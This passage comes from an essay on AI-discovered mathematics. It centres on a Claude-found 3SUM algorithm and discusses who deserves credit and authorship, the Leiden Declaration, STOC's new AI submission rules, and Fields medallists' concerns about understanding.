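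Progress was very fast once the proof was public. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks improvements to famous running times, listed a Lean-verified 3SUM algorithm with an exponent of 1.962 on 11 October, less than a week after the write-up appeared. The saving in the exponent had grown almost fiftyfold, from 0.0008 to 0.038. Plenty of people evidently had the skill and tools to work on the problem, and they already had most of them in September, before they knew the hypothesis was false.

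Vassilevska Williams recognized her own plan in Claude's proof, but experts are not always so close to an AI-generated result. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) discusses an AI-generated method for multiplying large integers that builds directly on an algorithm Harvey published with Joris van der Hoeven in 2021. Harvey does not claim to have nearly found the new method. Most experts had thought the old bound was optimal, and after two weeks of hard work with Fable's help, Harvey understood only a small part of the new paper.

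Harvey still thinks results like these were bound to appear soon, but for a different reason. He expects other systems to follow now that one can solve such problems, and he calls the question of who got there first "a historical footnote". The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports this view, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced their proofs within a day of each other. If Anthropic's model had not found the 3SUM algorithm, another company's might have done so within months. The field would then still have learned of it from an AI company, and Akmal's notes would have stayed on Overleaf.

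## Who gets credit for a proof found by a machine

Mathematicians normally assume that the people named on a paper discovered its results and will answer for any mistakes. Alman and Vassilevska Williams take full responsibility for the write-up, but they credit Claude with the discovery. According to Vassilevska Williams, some colleagues were excited by the paper, others were enraged, and nearly everyone was scared. Much of the argument since then has been about credit.

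### Five contributions

The result depended on at least five kinds of work, done by different people and machines.

| Contribution | Who made it | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the earlier ideas | Strassen, Schönhage, Coppersmith and the people who built the reductions | Whether the whole field shares the credit for the discovery |
| Finding the proof | An internal Claude model | Whether to credit the model, the company or its employees |
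| Checking it | The two authors, then another Anthropic model using Lean | Very little |
| Explaining it | The two authors, with help from Claude | Why Anthropic approached them and not others |
| Extending it | The two authors, and later Majdoddin, Chan and others | How much credit to give for work that a public model can repeat |

Credit for finding the proof is the hardest to assign. The authors credit Claude, while Gasarch, on Computational Complexity, credits Anthropic. Vassilevska Williams asks whether the person who writes the prompt deserves credit, including when the prompt only tells the model to solve the problem. The Anthropic employee in this case did even less, asking about cryptographic constructions rather than 3SUM. The write-up does not name the employee.

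The people who built the model also have a claim to credit. In May 2026, OpenAI published a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author. Lance Fortnow describes the reaction in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Gasarch had named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Fortnow agreed with Bubeck in that case but expected harder cases. By Bubeck's reasoning, Anthropic has a better claim than the employee who ran the session.

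Credit for the authors' extensions is easier to assign. One of them, the data structure, refutes the hinted OMv conjectures, which Vassilevska Williams had wanted to do since 2019. But when she gave Akmal's notes to two public models, each also refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting from human credit everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. By this rule, the notes would earn more credit than the finished refutation, because the models failed without them. Oddly, the credit for a piece of work would also shrink after its publication, because standard tools keep improving.

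### Whether the whole field made the discovery

Vassilevska Williams argues that the whole field now shares the credit for discoveries, because models use everyone's ideas at once and the sources get lost. Readers can hardly tell whether an idea came from the authors or a machine, or whose work the machine was using. They can still see whether a paper brings new understanding, so she thinks individuals can get credit only for communicating it.

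Researchers in the field contributed very unequally to this result. It depends on a few old papers on matrix multiplication and on reductions that about a dozen people developed from 2010 onwards, all of which the refutation could cite. Building on other people's work has never ruled out individual credit. Coppersmith used Schönhage's identity and still gets credit for the 1982 method. By the same standard, the credit for pruning Coppersmith's recursion belongs to whoever thought of it, and nobody has pointed to an earlier publication that did it successfully.

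Her argument is stronger for ideas that were never published. The write-up's acknowledgements do not name Akmal, and Vassilevska Williams described the notes publicly only a week later. Without her account, Akmal's part in the history would not have been publicly known.

Sharing credit with everyone can also be unfair to the few people whose ideas a model used. In *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) relays a complaint from the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun. They believe that an OpenAI model absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about a conjecture of Gromov's and used them in its proof. If they are right, OpenAI owes credit to Thom and Kun, and thanking the field as a whole would hide this. No such complaint is known in the 3SUM case.

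Older work can lose its credit even if every author cites carefully. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians usually cite only the results they use directly, not the earlier work behind them. A paper that improves the new 3SUM exponent will cite the write-up but may not cite Coppersmith. As AI-generated proofs multiply, more of the human work will be several citations removed from the newest papers.

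### What a reader can tell

Readers can tell a good deal about where the write-up's ideas came from, because it names the discoverer on the first page and later lists what Anthropic sent the authors and what they added. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements about the use of AI. It opens with its own statement, which lists fact-checking and help with recalling words and with the bibliography, and adds that a human did all the writing.

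But Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not run the session in which Claude found the algorithm, which limited what they could disclose about it. In the June 2026 paper that first led Vassilevska Williams to use language models for research, Yinzhan Xu and several colleagues explained a proof they had obtained through ChatGPT. By contrast, they could describe first-hand how they got their proof, and no company had to choose someone to explain it.

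Even people who do their own prompting may not know where an idea came from, and no disclosure rule can fix that. Vassilevska Williams warns that a model can pass on someone else's research without attribution, and that its user may then mistake the idea for their own intuition.

Her second premise is that readers can still judge the understanding a paper brings. Experts can indeed tell whether an explanation helps, but they can't tell from its clarity who produced it, because models can both find and explain proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, describes how mathematicians simplified OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with an OpenAI model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, generally avoids reading AI papers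 directly and starts by asking a model for the main ideas.

Claude also helped write the 3SUM paper. If models get better at exposition, credit for explaining a proof may become as hard to assign as credit for finding it.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that the profession rely less on papers and move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. They want hiring to depend more on talks, discussion, mentoring and joint work, and graduate training to include more oral examination. These methods test whether a person understands a result, which a well-written paper no longer proves.

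### Who signs the paper

Most publishers do not accept AI tools as authors. Fortnow explains that they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, which holds that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) goes further and reserves credit as well as responsibility for humans. A working group wrote it after a conference in Leiden, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks authors to disclose their tools, take responsibility for correctness and citations, actively look for the sources of a result, and say so if they cannot attribute an idea properly.

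Alman and Vassilevska Williams meet most of these standards, but crediting Claude goes against the clause on human authorship. That clause does not cover what to write when a machine made the discovery. Without crediting Claude, they would have had to claim the discovery for themselves, credit other people or leave the discoverer out. The Declaration describes mathematical results as belonging to specific authors who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness, but here a model made the discovery and two people took responsibility for it.

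Several mathematicians explained that they did not sign the Declaration because they believed an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Michael Harris, a member of the working group, replies in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that the clause is a political statement and does not follow logically from a universal concept of an author. His defence of human authorship is reasonable, but it does not settle who found a particular algorithm. One can refuse to list Claude as an author, for political or practical reasons, and still report that it made the discovery, as the write-up does.

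AI companies vary in how they sign their own papers. OpenAI signed the unit distance paper as a company. Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of some papers, but the repository record for its paper on 3-SAT lists the company as author. In that record, Anthropic credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model and says its researchers worked with Claude on the presentation. Unlike a model, a company can take responsibility for a mistake, but readers cannot tell from a company's name which person understands the proof and can answer questions about it.

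The write-up's arrangement is more informative than any of these because it names both the discoverer and two people who can explain the result. It depended on Anthropic finding two outsiders willing to sign a paper about a discovery they had not made.

### Who sees an unpublished proof

Vassilevska Williams reports that some researchers were sad and angry that Anthropic had contacted her and Alman but not them. She does not name these researchers or quote their complaints. She replies that she and Alman were among the people who could have written the paper, and that someone else might have written it better. She encourages others to write their own accounts of this result and of any other result from a language model.

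Her reply shows that the two were qualified, which few people would doubt, but it does not explain why others had to wait. Early access gave Alman and Vassilevska Williams up to five weeks to derive consequences before anyone else could start, and the refutation of the hinted OMv conjectures came out of that period. Meanwhile, other researchers may have been working on lower bounds based on hypotheses that Anthropic already knew to be false.

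The arrangement also helped everyone else, because the first public version came with references, an explanation for non-experts and a long list of consequences. When OpenAI released a large batch of proofs in early October, mathematicians had to do much of this work afterwards. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public repository where they can revise OpenAI's papers, many of which had incomplete citations or unclear proofs. Anyone with the right speciality can take part, which is fairer than choosing two people in private, but the community has to repair the papers after the company has announced the results.

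A company could combine the two approaches by publishing the raw proof immediately and paying experts to write a better version. Others could start work the same day. The company would lose control over the announcement, and a rival might publish the first readable account, but neither should matter much to mathematicians.

Anthropic required confidentiality and offered payment. By contrast, the three academics OpenAI recruited to organize a review of the 3-SAT proofs signed no confidentiality agreement and took no money, according to Novaknown, which cites *Science*. But that review was still going on a month after the announcement, when there was less to keep secret.

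The most serious published allegation about such choices concerns OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Torres's summary in *No. 025*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI proposed a write-up with Buckmaster as sole author, excluding Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. If Buckmaster's account of this private conversation is accurate, a company that holds an unpublished proof can influence which humans get credit for it, and may do so for commercial reasons. Nobody is known to have accused Anthropic of this in the 3SUM case.

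Critics had objected to secrecy before either dispute. According to Silicon Reckoner, Rodrigo Ochigame, another member of the Leiden working group, said that results such as OpenAI's on unit distances "raise deep worries about closed access". Ochigame also mentioned inadequate attribution and a lack of transparency about methods. The write-up largely corrected the attribution, but outsiders still have no access to the model that found the proof.

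The Leiden Declaration also calls for mathematicians who work with companies to have legal support, because bargaining power is unequal, and to be free to speak openly about corporate policies. Anthropic's agreement with the two authors evidently left them some freedom, since Vassilevska Williams argued publicly that the company's internal model had been unnecessary.

### Doubts about a conference submission

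Theoretical computer scientists publish their best work mainly at conferences, and STOC, the annual Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the two most prestigious. About three weeks before its deadline of 2 November 2026, Vassilevska Williams wrote that she was reluctant to submit the write-up because she was unsure what a publication now means when the community is so divided over credit. She expected most submissions to contain AI-generated results, as hers would, and had begun to question whether the field needs STOC as a publication venue at all.

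The write-up would have met the conference's new rules. All listed authors must be human, which excludes both Claude and OpenAI. Authors must also take responsibility for the paper, post it publicly before the deadline and disclose any substantive use of AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had done all of this by 5 October.

The organizers give their reasons in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The conference exists to select the best papers and to give researchers a place to learn about new work. AI makes both harder, because people can now produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and may not be able to answer basic questions after a talk. The organizers also feared a sharp rise in submissions. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and they predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list of submissions contains 1,665.

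The organizers require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the paper, to test whether the authors understand it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits. This brings the conference closer to Vassilevska Williams's view that understanding is what people can still judge. But a good talk does not make the speaker the discoverer of the result. The write-up would be an obvious choice if the conference is treated as a meeting place, since it changed what much of the field believes. An acceptance would be harder to interpret as a prize for the authors, because it could reward the extensions, the explanation or the algorithm that Claude found, and their CVs would not show which.

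### The Fields medallists' objection

While Anthropic was still keeping the algorithm confidential, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it usually required new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until it could go into a textbook. If companies use the same problems as benchmarks, they can collect solutions without producing the understanding that used to come with them.

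Several of their complaints do not apply to the write-up. They object to hurried announcements that leave no time to write a proper paper, isolate the new method or cite earlier work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did all three before the announcement. The charge of chasing a benchmark does not fit the discovery either, since the session began with a question about cryptography. Within weeks, other people working with the method had simplified the proof, replaced the identity at its centre and extended the result to new problems, often with AI's help.

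Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects this to become normal. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that it may take a "village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's output. Already, no one person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages. Nguyen's employer builds AI systems, but the comparison is fair, and the response to the write-up supports it.

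The write-up does not resolve the medallists' worry about pace. Even with a model's help, two leading experts needed most of a month to make one proof readable. Three weeks after they finished, Anthropic released its 3-SAT paper, labelled as only partly understood by humans. Unless models also do most of the explaining, companies can produce proofs like these much faster than experts can write them up.

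A good paper also does not replace the training that people get from working on a problem. The medallists say they often suggest problems to students mainly to develop the students' skills. Akmal's failed attempts to refute the hinted conjectures may have been useful in this way. A problem stops being useful for training once it is solved, whether by a person or a machine. The medallists also warn more broadly that producing true-or-false answers in bulk, at an ever faster pace, "could destroy fertile ground" instead of bringing new ideas to life.
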